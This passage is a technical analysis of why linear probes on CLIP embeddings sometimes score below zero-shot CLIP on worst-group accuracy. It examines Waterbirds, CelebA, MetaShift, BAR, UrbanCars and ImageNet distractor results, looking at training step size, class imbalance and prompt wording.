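The hypothesis has to explain why the same SGD settings gave 65.9% with ViT-L/14. The reason may be that the two backbones produce embedding vectors of different lengths. CLIP's training and the zero-shot classifier both use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so nothing makes the lengths match. But Zhang and Ré write their probe as a function of the raw embedding $u$, not the unit-length $\hat u$, and length strongly affects a probe trained by SGD.

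Let $w=w_1-w_0$ be the difference between the probe's two weight vectors, $y_i$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and $p_i$ be the predicted probability of a waterbird. Ignoring momentum and the small weight penalty, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = 2\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,u_i .$$

If every embedding were $r$ times as long, the step would be $r$ times as long. The score $w^\top u$ multiplies the weights by the embedding again, so it would change $r^2$ times as fast. Halving the length of the embeddings therefore has the same effect on the scores as dividing the learning rate by four.

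A rough calculation shows how much this could matter here. With momentum 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as the learning rate alone would. Over 3,800 updates at $10^{-3}$, the total step size is

$$T = 3{,}800\times 10^{-3}\times 10 = 38 .$$

While the scores are still close to zero, the probe learns each principal direction of the embeddings separately. In each direction, it covers about $1-e^{-\lambda T/2}$ of the distance to its target, where $\lambda$ is the mean square of the embeddings along that direction. By the end, it has covered almost all of the distance for $\lambda=1$, 85% for $\lambda=0.1$, and only 17% for $\lambda=0.01$. Progress slows further once the scores grow.

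The values of $\lambda$ over all directions add up to the mean squared length of the embeddings. For 1,024-coordinate embeddings of length 1, the average $\lambda$ is about 0.001, and the probe would go 2% of the way to its minimum in a direction with that value. For embeddings of length 10, the average is about 0.1, and the probe would go 84% of the way. Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive training is to length. A difference in length between RN-50 and ViT-L/14 embeddings could leave one probe barely trained and the other close to its minimum, but Zhang and Ré do not report the lengths.

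The weight penalty hardly matters over a run this short. At $5\times10^{-5}$ and $T=38$, it shrinks the weights by about 0.2% in total.

The adapter result suggests the same thing. Zhang and Ré trained the adapter with the same learning rate, batch size, penalty and number of epochs, but its scores are cosine similarities divided by a temperature of 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies the scores by 100, which makes the gradients much larger, and cosine similarity fixes the vectors' length, which removes the dependence on backbone. The adapter is also nonlinear and uses batch normalization, so its better result could have other causes.

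The probes of Dai and Joshi did well after a single epoch, which is 38 updates if they used batches of 128, so a short run is not enough to explain a failure. This could have happened if the optimizer took much larger steps, because convergence depends on the step size as well as the number of epochs.

The recipe of Zhu and colleagues is a more serious difficulty for the hypothesis. Its learning rate starts at a fifth of the 2022 value and falls to zero, so the total step size is about 4, a tenth of the original. Yet their three probes reached 57% to 67% worst-group accuracy. Starting from the zero-shot weights would have helped, since a slow run stays near its starting point, but the probes ended 10 to 33 points above the zero-shot figures, so they must have moved some distance. If the results do come from that recipe, the hypothesis holds only if the embeddings of RN-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16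 are considerably longer than those of RN-50, or vary more in the useful directions.

### An experiment that would settle it

The test takes little compute, because it uses only 4,795 training embeddings and does not run the backbone again. The experimenter would measure the lengths of the RN-50 and ViT-L/14 embeddings and repeat the original SGD run, recording the training loss and all four group accuracies on training and test images after each epoch. The experimenter would then fit the same loss with the same penalty by L-BFGS until the gradient is close to zero.

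If the converged probe scores around 60% on the worst group, incomplete training caused the drop. If it stays near 8%, ERM learns a poor rule from the RN-50 embeddings, and the cause must be overfitting or greater weight on the background. Group accuracies on the training images would help distinguish these two causes.

Varying the SGD run would identify what slowed it down. One variation is to multiply the RN-50 embeddings by a constant to match the length of the ViT-L/14 embeddings, and to multiply the penalty by the square of that constant so that the best classifier stays the same. If length is the problem, this change alone should remove most of the drop. Other variations are to raise the learning rate to $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$, and to start from zero, random weights and the text weights. A converged probe should reach the same solution from all three starts.

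### When the background matches every time

Petryk and colleagues also trained on Waterbirds-100%, a version in which every training image has the matching background. The training set has 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water, while the test set has the usual mix. Here the probe's worst-group accuracy did fall below that of zero-shot CLIP, at 32.2% against 43.5%. Its mean accuracy over the four groups was also lower, at 68.4% against 73.2%.

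The standard training set differs mainly in that it includes 240 birds on the wrong background. The same kind of probe trained with those images scored 24.7 points higher on the worst group. Having 5% counterexamples in the training set was therefore enough to raise the probe's worst-group accuracy from below zero-shot CLIP's to above it.

The worst group on Waterbirds-100% seems to have been landbirds on water, rather than the usual worst group, waterbirds on land. The unrounded score of 32.15% corresponds to 725 of the 2,255 images of landbirds on water, and no whole number of the 642 images of waterbirds on land gives that percentage. A general preference for the more common class would have raised accuracy on landbirds, so the background must have had a stronger effect.

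*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar drop for a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt backbone, from 73.9% worst-group accuracy on the standard dataset to 18.7% on Waterbirds-100%. Its method is labeled LP-FT, which usually means training a probe and then fine-tuning the whole network, so this is not a pure probe result.

The RN-50 probe had 240 counterexamples in its training data, but its 7.9% is far below the score of a logistic regression that had none. The backbones may differ, but the gap is hard to explain by the correlation in the data alone.

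### The zero-shot score depends on the prompt

A probe's gain or loss also depends on the zero-shot score next to it, and for Waterbirds that score varies widely:

| Source and prompt | RN-50, worst group | RN-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré, "This is a picture of a waterbird." | 36.6 | 92.2 | 25.7 |
| Zhang and Ré, appendix figures | 49.8 | 91.0 | Not listed |
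| Zhu and colleagues, "a type of bird, a photo of a waterbird" | 54.2 | 92.4 | 26.5 |
| Zhang and Ré, prompts that also name the background | 55.9 | 87.8 | 27.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, prompts that also name the background | 46.4 | 91.7 | 25.4 |

The appendix figure of 49.8% may be a copying error, but even without it, worst-group accuracy for RN-50 ranges from 36.6% to 55.9%. Average accuracy differs by only 0.2 points between the 36.6% and 54.2% results, so it hides most of this variation. A new prompt changes both the direction of the classifier's weight vector and its threshold, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

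No prompt wording helps consistently. Naming the background raised the RN-50 score from 36.6% to 55.9% in one paper and lowered it from 54.2% to 46.4% in the other. The ViT-L/14 score hardly varied across the two papers' prompts, but it is 45.3% in Dehdashtian and colleagues' results, almost 20 points higher than in those papers.

Petryk and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text prompts work poorly here because "landbird" and "waterbird" are rare words on the web, so few of CLIP's training captions use them. A probe learns the two categories from labeled photographs, so it does not need the words. Part of its advantage on Waterbirds may therefore come from the awkward class names, and would shrink if the prompts described the birds better.

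Changing the prompt could produce most or all of the smaller gains. The ViT-B/32 probe beat zero-shot CLIP by 9.8 points, less than the 17.6-point difference between two RN-50 prompts. Dai and Joshi's ResNet probe beat their own baseline by 25 points, but would beat the best ordinary RN-50 prompt by only 7.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a much higher zero-shot result. OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 70.1% of waterbirds on land, 88.3% of waterbirds on water, 90.5% of landbirds on water and 99.1% of landbirds on land. The average weighted by the training proportions is about 96%, as good as several of the probes, and only one probe in the first table has a higher worst-group score. The paper describes the task as involving fine-grained categories of birds, so the prompts may have named species instead of the two broad classes. The probes' usual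 advantage on Waterbirds is therefore over zero-shot classifiers with generic prompts, and better prompts might remove much of it.

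## CelebA: a large drop and a shifting baseline

The drop on CelebA is easier to reproduce than the one on Waterbirds. Probes from three research groups, and several other methods trained on the same labels, recognize blond men poorly. The size of the drop is less certain because it depends heavily on the prompts used for the zero-shot score. Published zero-shot scores for the worst group with ViT-L/14 range from 27.0% to 82.9%, and the lowest is slightly below the score of Zhang and Ré's probe.

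### Why blond men become the worst group

The training counts put blond men at a disadvantage from the start. The log-odds of blond hair are the natural logarithm of the number of blond people divided by the number of non-blond people:

| People in the training set | Blond | Not blond | Log-odds of blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24,267 | 138,503 | −1.742 |
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | −1.141 |
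| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | −3.876 |

Among men, the log-odds against being blond are 3.876. Class imbalance accounts for 1.742 of this, and the link between hair color and sex accounts for the other 2.134. Among women, that link favors blond hair and offsets 0.601 of the 1.742 from class imbalance.

A classifier that minimizes average loss and can tell men from women therefore needs much stronger evidence to call a man blond than to call a woman blond. The evidence from the hair has to outweigh odds of 48 to 1 against blond for a man, but only 3.1 to 1 for a woman. This difference matters because light brown hair and poor lighting leave many doubtful cases. CelebA's attribute labels add more doubt because they are inconsistent and partly inaccurate, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

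According to that study, sex should be a hard shortcut for a network to learn, because detecting it requires combining many facial features. A probe on CLIP embeddings avoids this difficulty because the encoder has already combined them. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used zero-shot CLIP to predict the male/female label in CelebA. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 95.8% with RN-50 and 97.1% with ViT-L/14. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for the same task on Adience, another face dataset.

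A small model gives an idea of how much this could cost blond men. Suppose that a single number $x$ summarizes a person's hair. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered on $d/2$ for blond people and $-d/2$ for everyone else. If $\theta$ is the log-odds against blond hair, the most accurate rule predicts "blond" when $d\,x>\theta$. It is then right for these shares of blond and non-blond people:

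$$\Phi\!\left(\frac d2-\frac{\theta}{d}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac d2+\frac{\theta}{d}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule that ignores sex has $\theta=1.742$ for everyone. A rule that uses sex has $\theta=3.876$ for men and $1.141$ for women. Setting $d=2.57$ gives the second rule an average accuracy of 94.7%, the same as Zhang and Ré's probes:

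| Accuracy in the model (%) | Rule that ignores sex | Rule that uses sex |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 72.8 | 41.2 |
| Blond women | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Non-blond men | 97.5 | 99.7 |
| Non-blond women | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| Average | 93.8 | 94.7 |

Using sex raises average accuracy by only 0.9 points and lowers accuracy on blond men by 32 points, but ERM still favors it because it minimizes average loss. A linear probe can follow this rule closely by putting weight on a direction that separates men from women, so that every man's score drops by about 2.7.

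The model's estimate of 41.2% accuracy for blond men depends on hair color being as easy to identify on men as on women. If it is harder on men, for example because their hair is shorter, accuracy for blond men would be lower.

### Other methods trained on the same labels

If the labels and the objective cause the drop, other methods that use them should show it too. Zhang and Ré trained an ordinary adapter with the same objective as their probe. Their nearest-neighbor lookup, which follows the earlier method TIP-Adapter, uses the labels but not the objective.

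*Prompt tuning* replaces the wording of the text prompt with learned vectors. Both Zhu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested a version called CoOp (Context Optimization), which leaves both CLIP encoders frozen and adjusts the vectors to lower the average loss on the labeled images. The table gives accuracies on CelebA in percent:

| Method | Source | RN-50, worst group | RN-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
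|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Zhang and Ré | 11.9 | 94.7 | 28.3 | 94.7 |
| Nearest-neighbor lookup | Zhang and Ré | 19.4 | 91.1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Prompt tuning | Jiang and colleagues | 32.2 | 95.3 | 23.9 | 94.4 |
| Prompt tuning | Zhu and colleagues | 35.0 | 94.8 | 26.7 | 94.6 |
| Adapter | Zhang and Ré | 36.1 | 94.2 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Adapter | Dehdashtian and colleagues | 41.9 | 94.7 | 40.0 | 94.3 |
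| Adapter for images and text | Zhu and colleagues | 60.6 | 94.4 | 54.4 | 94.5 |

Every worst-group score is below Zhang and Ré's zero-shot scores of 74.0% with RN-50 and 62.1% with ViT-L/14.

The nearest-neighbor lookup fits no weights, so incomplete training or a badly chosen weight vector can't explain its 19.4% accuracy. With a large training set, the nearest neighbor's label is roughly a random draw from the labels of very similar photographs. If those photographs mostly show men, few of the labels will be "blond".

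An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that this is the case for RN-50. They compressed the embeddings with UMAP, which keeps similar images close together, and grouped them with k-means, without using any labels. The clusters matched the male/female label for at least 95.5% of photographs in every CelebA group. A blond man's nearest neighbors are therefore probably almost all men, and only 2.0% of the men are blond. Hair must still affect which photographs count as similar, or the lookup would have scored about 2% instead of 19.4%.

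Prompt tuning keeps the form of the zero-shot classifier, which compares an unchanged image embedding with the text encoder's output for each class. Zhang and Ré chose their prompt for its worst-group accuracy and got 74.0% with RN-50, while training a prompt to minimize average loss gave 32.2% and 35.0%. A classifier whose weights come from the text encoder can therefore also do badly on blond men if its prompt is trained on labels to minimize average loss.

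Worst-group accuracy also fell when Jiang and colleagues tuned prompts for CLIP's RN-101 and ViT-B/32 backbones and for two other vision-language models, BLIP and ALIGN. It dropped by 36 to 54 points from each model's zero-shot result, to between 22.2% and 32.2%.

For adapters with RN-50, Zhang and Ré report 36.1% and Zhu and colleagues report 60.6%. Zhu and colleagues' adapter transforms the text embeddings as well as the image embeddings, and they trained it at a lower learning rate. Either difference may explain the higher score.

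The disagreement barely affects average accuracy, because blond men make up only 0.9% of the test set. A 24.5-point change in their accuracy moves the average by 0.2 points. Small details of a training recipe can therefore change the worst-group score a great deal while average accuracy stays almost the same. Results also vary when the same recipe is repeated. The worst-group scores of Dehdashtian and colleagues' adapters had error bars of 4.5 points with RN-50 and 5.6 with ViT-L/14.

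### How the prompt changes the zero-shot score

Zhang and Ré's example prompt for CelebA is "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair", and they do not print the prompt for the other class. Zhu and colleagues used the same words for blond hair and replaced "blond" with "non-blond" for the other class. *Clarify* (2024), a paper on correcting image classifiers with natural-language feedback, adds another set of results for ViT-L/14. Some of the sources also tried prompts that name the person's sex:

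| Source and prompt | RN-50, worst group | RN-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 74.0 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| Zhang and Ré, naming sex | 70.8 | 82.6 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 55.0 | 88.0 | 27.0 | 85.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues, naming sex | 53.4 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 83.1 |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | 75.9 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 87.6 |
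| Jiang and colleagues | 62.7 | 73.5 | 82.9 | 85.8 |
| *Clarify* | Not listed | Not listed | 74.3 | 80.6 |
| *Clarify*, naming sex | Not listed | Not listed | 68.9 | 77.9 |

With RN-50, the probe scores 11.9%, at least 41 points below every zero-shot score in the table. With ViT-L/14, it scores 28.3%, which is 34 to 55 points below every zero-shot score except the 27.0%.

The 27.0% baseline is weak. Its average accuracy of 85.9% is about what a classifier would get by answering "not blond" every time. Jiang and colleagues report almost the same average, 85.8%, with a worst-group accuracy 56 points higher.

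The baseline's 27.0% and the probe's 28.3% also seem to be accuracies on different groups. The standard test set has 180 blond men, and 27.0% can't be the accuracy on them, because 48 correct would give 26.7% and 49 would give 27.2%. The non-blond groups are so large that an accuracy of 27.0% on either would pull the average far below 85.9%. That leaves blond women, where 670 correct out of 2,480 would give 27.0%. The probe got at least 62% of blond women right, so its worst group was blond men. Compared with this baseline, the probe greatly improved accuracy on blond women, but the published figures do not show how accuracy on blond men changed.

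The same check suggests that RN-50's accuracy for blond men fell by more than its worst-group accuracy did. Zhang and Ré's zero-shot figure of 74.0% does not correspond to a whole number of the 180 photographs either, so their zero-shot classifier probably did worst on another group. If so, it recognized at least 134 of the 180 blond men (74.4%), while the probe recognized about 21, a drop of at least 62.5 points.

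Choosing prompts by worst-group accuracy can lower average accuracy. With ViT-L/14, Zhang and Ré's prompt has an average accuracy of 71.9%, 14 points lower than that of Zhu and colleagues. With that prompt, the classifier must have labeled at least 4,500 non-blond people in the test set as blond, although only 2,660 people in the set are blond. This trade-off is avoidable, since Dehdashtian and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report higher average and worst-group accuracy with the same backbone.

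Very small changes in prompt wording can greatly change worst-group accuracy. Pang and colleagues tried seven prompt templates with a Vision Transformer, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 28.8% to 77.9%. "A photo of a blond", paired with the same phrase for "not blond", scored 39.7%. Removing the opening "a" raised the score to 65.2%, while adding "people" to the end of the original prompt instead raised it to 76.1%.

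Part of the difficulty may be that the class "not blond" is hard to describe. A prompt for "non-blond hair" contains the word "blond", so its embedding may be close to that of the opposite class. More recent papers avoid the negation. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses "dark hair" in its group prompts, which leaves out people with red or grey hair. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) lists dark, black, brown, red, grey and auburn hair, and adds prompts for brunette and bald people.

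*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) found that adding keywords to the prompt can also raise or lower CLIP's worst-group accuracy, depending on the keywords. Zhu and colleagues list this method at 80.0% on the worst CelebA group and 87.2% on average with RN-50. Both figures are higher than the zero-shot classifier's in the 2022 experiment, so a well-chosen prompt would make the drop larger.

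Zhang and Ré used the validation set's group labels to select both the prompt and the probe, but this could help the prompt more. Changing the prompt can move the threshold a long way, while the probe was chosen from epochs and settings of training runs that all minimized average loss. A more even comparison would also adjust the probe's threshold on the validation images. In the model above, the best single threshold shift for all images would raise worst-group accuracy from 41% to 77% and lower average accuracy from 95% to 88%. If real embeddings behaved similarly, changing the threshold would be enough to raise the probe to the RN-50 zero-shot score.

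### Independent probes

Jiang and colleagues also list probe results, but all eight of their accuracies for Waterbirds and CelebA match Zhang and Ré's to the decimal, so they are almost certainly copies. The closest thing to a replication is still the experiment by Dehdashtian and colleagues, whose probes came within about two points of the original worst-group scores.

Dai and Joshi provide a more independent check, because they trained their probes for a single epoch. Worst-group accuracy was 38.9% with a ResNet (70 of the 180 blond men) and 47.2% with a Vision Transformer (85 of 180). They do not report zero-shot results for CelebA or the sizes of these backbones. The ResNet score is below all the RN-50 zero-shot scores in the table above, and the Vision Transformer score is below all the ViT-L/14 scores except the 27.0%.

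The drop therefore appears with a different training recipe, but it is smaller. Dai and Joshi's ResNet probe scored 27 points higher on worst-group accuracy than Zhang and Ré's RN-50 probe, and its average accuracy was also higher (95.3% compared with 94.7%). If both used RN-50, ERM can produce a better probe on these embeddings than Zhang and Ré's, as on Waterbirds.

The model of hair and sex also suggests that something besides the odds affected the 2022 probe. It predicts about 41% accuracy for blond men, close to Dai and Joshi's 38.9% and the image-only adapters' 36.1% to 41.9%. Dai and Joshi also trained a ResNet probe with balanced groups, and it reached 89.8% on its worst group, which corresponds to $d\approx2.54$ in the model. With the original odds, this $d$ gives a similar 40% for blond men. To get the 2022 probe's 11.9%, $d$ would have to be only 1.84 for men, and then even a balanced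 classifier could not exceed 82% on both blond and non-blond men.

Incomplete training could explain some of the remaining gap. The same rough calculation gives the 2022 probe a total step size of 636 on CelebA, compared with 38 on Waterbirds. The probe would have covered 96% of the distance to its target in a direction where the mean square of the embeddings is 0.01, but only 27% where it is 0.001. If sex varies along a direction with a large mean square, and the finer differences in hair color along directions with small ones, the probe would learn sex first and might still be learning hair color when training ended.

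The clustering experiment offers some support for this. In RN-50 embeddings, the clusters matched sex for at least 95.5% of every group, but with ViT-L/14 the figure was only 62.4%. Sex therefore seems to dominate the RN-50 embeddings more, and RN-50 also has the lower probe score. Two backbones are too few to establish a pattern. As on Waterbirds, a converged fit would settle the question, and Holstege and colleagues' procedure for CelebA hair color could be applied to RN-50 embeddings.

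Dai and Joshi also changed the embeddings without retraining the probe. They removed the direction of another photograph's embedding from each test embedding. When the other photograph showed a bald celebrity of the same sex, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.3% with the ResNet and 83.9% with the Vision Transformer, while average accuracy fell to about 88%. A bald face carries information about sex but not hair color, so the rise in worst-group accuracy looks like evidence that the probe had misclassified some blond men because they were men.

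However, removing the direction of an unrelated bird photograph also raised worst-group accuracy, to 55.6% and 58.9%. This may be because all CLIP image embeddings share a component that acts as part of the probe's threshold. Removing any photograph's direction would remove some of that component and could make the probe more likely to predict "blond" for everyone. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of sex from the effect of the threshold.

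Results for other CelebA attributes suggest that blond hair is an extreme case. Dai and Joshi's ordinary probes correctly classified 88.2% of the minority group for black hair and 76.8% for brown hair. These figures have no matching zero-shot scores, so they do not show whether the probes did better or worse than the prompts.

Among people labeled as having high cheekbones, Dehdashtian and colleagues measured the difference between the shares of men and women who were correctly recognized. Training a probe widened this gap from 5.8 to 19.0 points with RN-50 and from 2.8 to 14.0 with ViT-L/14. But the zero-shot classifiers averaged only 50.5% and 48.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing, which would produce no gap on average. The probes averaged 84.8%, so the wider gap does not mean that they were less accurate than zero-shot CLIP for either sex.

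## MetaShift, BAR and ImageNet distractors

Waterbirds and CelebA both have classes that are awkward to name in a prompt and groups that are very rare in training. The probe also lowers worst-group accuracy on some benchmarks with clearer class names or milder imbalances, including a cat-and-dog task where zero-shot CLIP reaches 86% or better. However, several of these drops reflect only a few test images.

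### Cats, dogs and six actions

MetaShift asks whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the spurious attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Zhu and colleagues used a version with these group sizes:

| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor cats | 630 | 345 |
| Outdoor cats | 153 | 65 |
| Indoor dogs | 402 | 191 |
| Outdoor dogs | 635 | 273 |

Dogs outnumber cats outdoors by only 4 to 1, whereas landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1 in Waterbirds.

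BAR (Biased Action Recognition) has six actions, each with a typical location in the training photographs: climbing on rock walls, diving underwater, fishing on the water's surface, racing on paved tracks, throwing on playing fields, and pole vaulting against the sky. The test photographs show the same actions in other places. Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of the test images into the training set, which gave them 36 counterexamples among 1,797 training images, including only three for throwing.

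| Dataset and backbone | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, probe | Average, zero-shot | Average, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, RN-50 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| BAR, RN-50 | 74.4 | 54.9 | Not listed | Not listed |
| BAR, ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 89.0 | Not listed | Not listed |

The MetaShift drops involve very few photographs. With RN-50, zero-shot CLIP almost certainly recognized 56 of the 65 outdoor cats and the probe 49. With ViT-L/14, the zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 93.2% fits only indoor dogs (178 of 191), so zero-shot CLIP must have recognized at least 61 outdor cats, while the probe recognized 55. If the RN-50 probe missed seven cats that zero-shot CLIP recognized, and recognized none that zero-shot CLIP missed, a difference that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 64 comparisons of equally good classifiers.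 The evidence is weaker if each classifier recognized some cats that the other missed.

The zero-shot baseline is stable here. "Cat" and "dog" are common words in captions, and adding the scene to the prompt changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points with either backbone.

The MetaShift drop is puzzling because Zhu and colleagues started each probe from the zero-shot weights and used a very small learning rate for the first epoch. After that epoch's roughly 15 tiny updates, the classifier should have been almost identical to zero-shot CLIP, and selection by worst-group validation accuracy could have kept it. Their result for WiSE-FT, which mixes the two classifiers, equals the RN-50 zero-shot result on both measures. This suggests that the zero-shot classifier did better on the validation images than any mixture. Perhaps a later epoch did well on a few validation images and worse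 on the test set. Or the probe results may come from a different recipe, as the Waterbirds results almost certainly do.

The group sizes explain only part of the drop. If cats and dogs are as easy to separate as the RN-50 zero-shot average suggests, then in the normal-distribution model applied earlier to CelebA, odds of 4 to 1 would lower accuracy on outdoor cats by about six points, or four of the 65. Using the background in this way should also raise average accuracy, but the RN-50 probe's average fell by a point. Overfitting to 1,820 training images or incomplete training would fit that result better. The ViT-L/14 probe's average rose, so greater weight on the background remains a plausible explanation for that probe.

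BAR has no validation set, so Zhu and colleagues tested the probe from the last epoch. With RN-50, the worst-group scores correspond to 61 of the 82 throwing images for zero-shot CLIP and 45 for the probe. That difference is about 2.7 standard errors even if the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples, which makes it the best-supported drop in the table. The ViT-L/14 probe recognized at least six more throwing images than zero-shot CLIP. Throwing is the smallest class, with 140 training images, so class imbalance could explain the RN-50 drop just as well as the lack of counterexamples. Accuracy on images of throwing at playing fields would help distinguish the two explanations, but the test set has no such images.

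Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, also compared the two classifiers on BAR with ViT-L/14. Their probe was a logistic regression that gave each class equal weight. Worst-group accuracy was 74.7% for zero-shot CLIP, 70.4% for a probe trained with 1% counterexamples, and 78.9% for one trained with 5%. The unrounded figures match 53, 50 and 56 correct images out of 71, so each probe differs from zero-shot CLIP by only three images. The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds, but a difference of three images on BAR is too small to confirm it.

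### Newer encoders

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tests probes on more recent models, including CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and SigLIP 2, a Google model with a different training loss. It uses Waterbirds and introduces a gender classification task made by pasting people from the COCO photo collection onto new scenes. Most women in the training set appear in kitchens and most men on construction sites, while the test set has equal numbers in all four groups.

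| Encoder | Dataset | Worst group, zero-shot | Probe, 95% matching backgrounds | Probe, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 51.3 | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| LAION CLIP, ConvNeXt | Waterbirds | 47.2 | 57.1 | 31.3 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 50.9 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| LAION CLIP, ViT-B/16 | COCO gender | 48.3 | 23.4 | 5.3 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | COCO gender | 64.2 | 32.3 | 9.3 |

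The earlier pattern holds for all three encoders on Waterbirds. The probe beats zero-shot classification when its training set has some counterexamples and does worse when it has none. Without counterexamples, the data used to train the encoder made little difference. Probes on four ViT-B/16 CLIP models, from OpenAI, LAION, MetaCLIP and DataComp, scored between 19.6% and 22.3%.

On the gender task, the probe lost 25 to 32 points even with 5% counterexamples. With LAION CLIP, its average accuracy on the balanced test set also fell, from 71.4% to 57.3%. A classifier that used only the background would average 50%, so this probe seems to have learned mostly to distinguish kitchens from construction sites. However, the gender labels seem to come from automatic zero-shot classification of the original photographs. If so, the comparison favors the zero-shot classifiers, because they would partly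 be reproducing labels made the same way.

Mertia and colleagues found that linear probes on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 mostly had much higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP. On BFFHQ, a set of faces with age as the class and a demographic attribute as the shortcut, zero-shot CLIP scored 37.6% on the worst group. The probe scored 78.0% when 0.5% of the training examples were counterexamples to the shortcut, and 92.0% when 5% were. On Waterbirds, with a higher-resolution version of the backbone, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% for zero-shot CLIP to 73.7% for the probe.

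The UrbanCars result is harder to interpret. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and each image has two spurious attributes, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The published statistics on pairs of training images imply about 4,000 images per class, with 95% matching their class on each attribute. If the mismatches are independent, only about ten images per class mismatch on both, and cars of the other class outnumber them 361 to 1 among training images with the same types of background and object. The probe still scored 38.7% on the worst group with both attributes mismatched, compared with 0.0% for zero-shot CLIP.

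But that zero-shot classifier had an overall accuracy of 50.0%, no better than guessing, so its prompts were probably poorly suited to the task. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), three CLIP backbones averaged 62% to 64% accuracy on UrbanCars, but only 33% to 36% when only the background was mismatched.

Better prompts might reverse the comparison. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* used prompts naming car types such as "sedan" and "pickup", because "urban" and "country" could also describe the background. With these prompts, models trained on OpenAI's data had an average worst-group accuracy of 48.7%, ten points above the probe. Individual models varied widely, so ViT-L/14 may have scored higher or lower than this average.

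### ImageNet distractors

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared text-based and linear classifiers on images that CLIP tends to confuse with an ImageNet class. To find such distractors, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Many of these vectors correspond to a recognizable visual concept. For a component with activation $a_j$, they estimated its contribution to the cosine similarity $y$ between image and class name as

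$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

For each class, they measured the mean and standard deviation of $R_j$ on about 200 images. They then took images of other classes that also scored highly for the class name, and flagged components whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above the mean. They checked the flagged components by hand and found 76 cases of words with several meanings (such as "crane"), 78 of compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), 21 of writing in the image, and 57 of spurious correlations. Their tests of spurious correlations also used 50 ImageNet artifacts known from earlier work.

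Their main measure, the *spurious AUC*, is the probability that a random image of the class scores higher than a random distractor. A second measure, the *valid AUC*, uses unrelated images in place of the distractors. They tested several Vision Transformers trained on LAION, DataComp and DFN data. They trained the linear classifiers on embeddings of ImageNet's test set, which has 50 images per class.

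The text-based classifiers were more robust to spurious correlations, while the linear classifiers did much better on ambiguous words and on writing in the image. Dreyer and colleagues show the AUC values for this comparison only in plots, but they give numbers for the effect of better prompts. Longer class descriptions combined with several templates raised the spurious AUC by 0.151 for words with several meanings, such as "crane", 0.117 for writing and 0.055 for compound nouns. They brought no measurable improvement for spurious correlations, where the change was −0.005 with a standard error of 0.012.

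This result is better evidence about the cause than most worst-group scores are. Adding a constant to every score for a class leaves the AUC unchanged, so a badly placed threshold cannot lower it. The classes were equal in size, which rules out class imbalance. The linear classifiers' weight vectors must therefore rank these distractors higher than the text embeddings do, though overfitting could be part of the reason, since there were only 50 images per class.

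The choice of distractors could bias the comparison in either direction. The automatic search targeted images that caused errors in the text-based classifier on ViT-B/16, which disadvantages that classifier. The 50 known artifacts are specific to ImageNet, which may disadvantage classifiers trained on ImageNet.

Dreyer and colleagues also trained a linear probe on embeddings from a CLIP model for skin lesions, using 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions. Adding red to the test photographs lowered the probe's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The probe had evidently learned to associate redness with lesions other than melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues report no text-based classifier for this task, so the experiment does not show whether training a probe made the problem worse.

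### Does a strong zero-shot start predict a fall?

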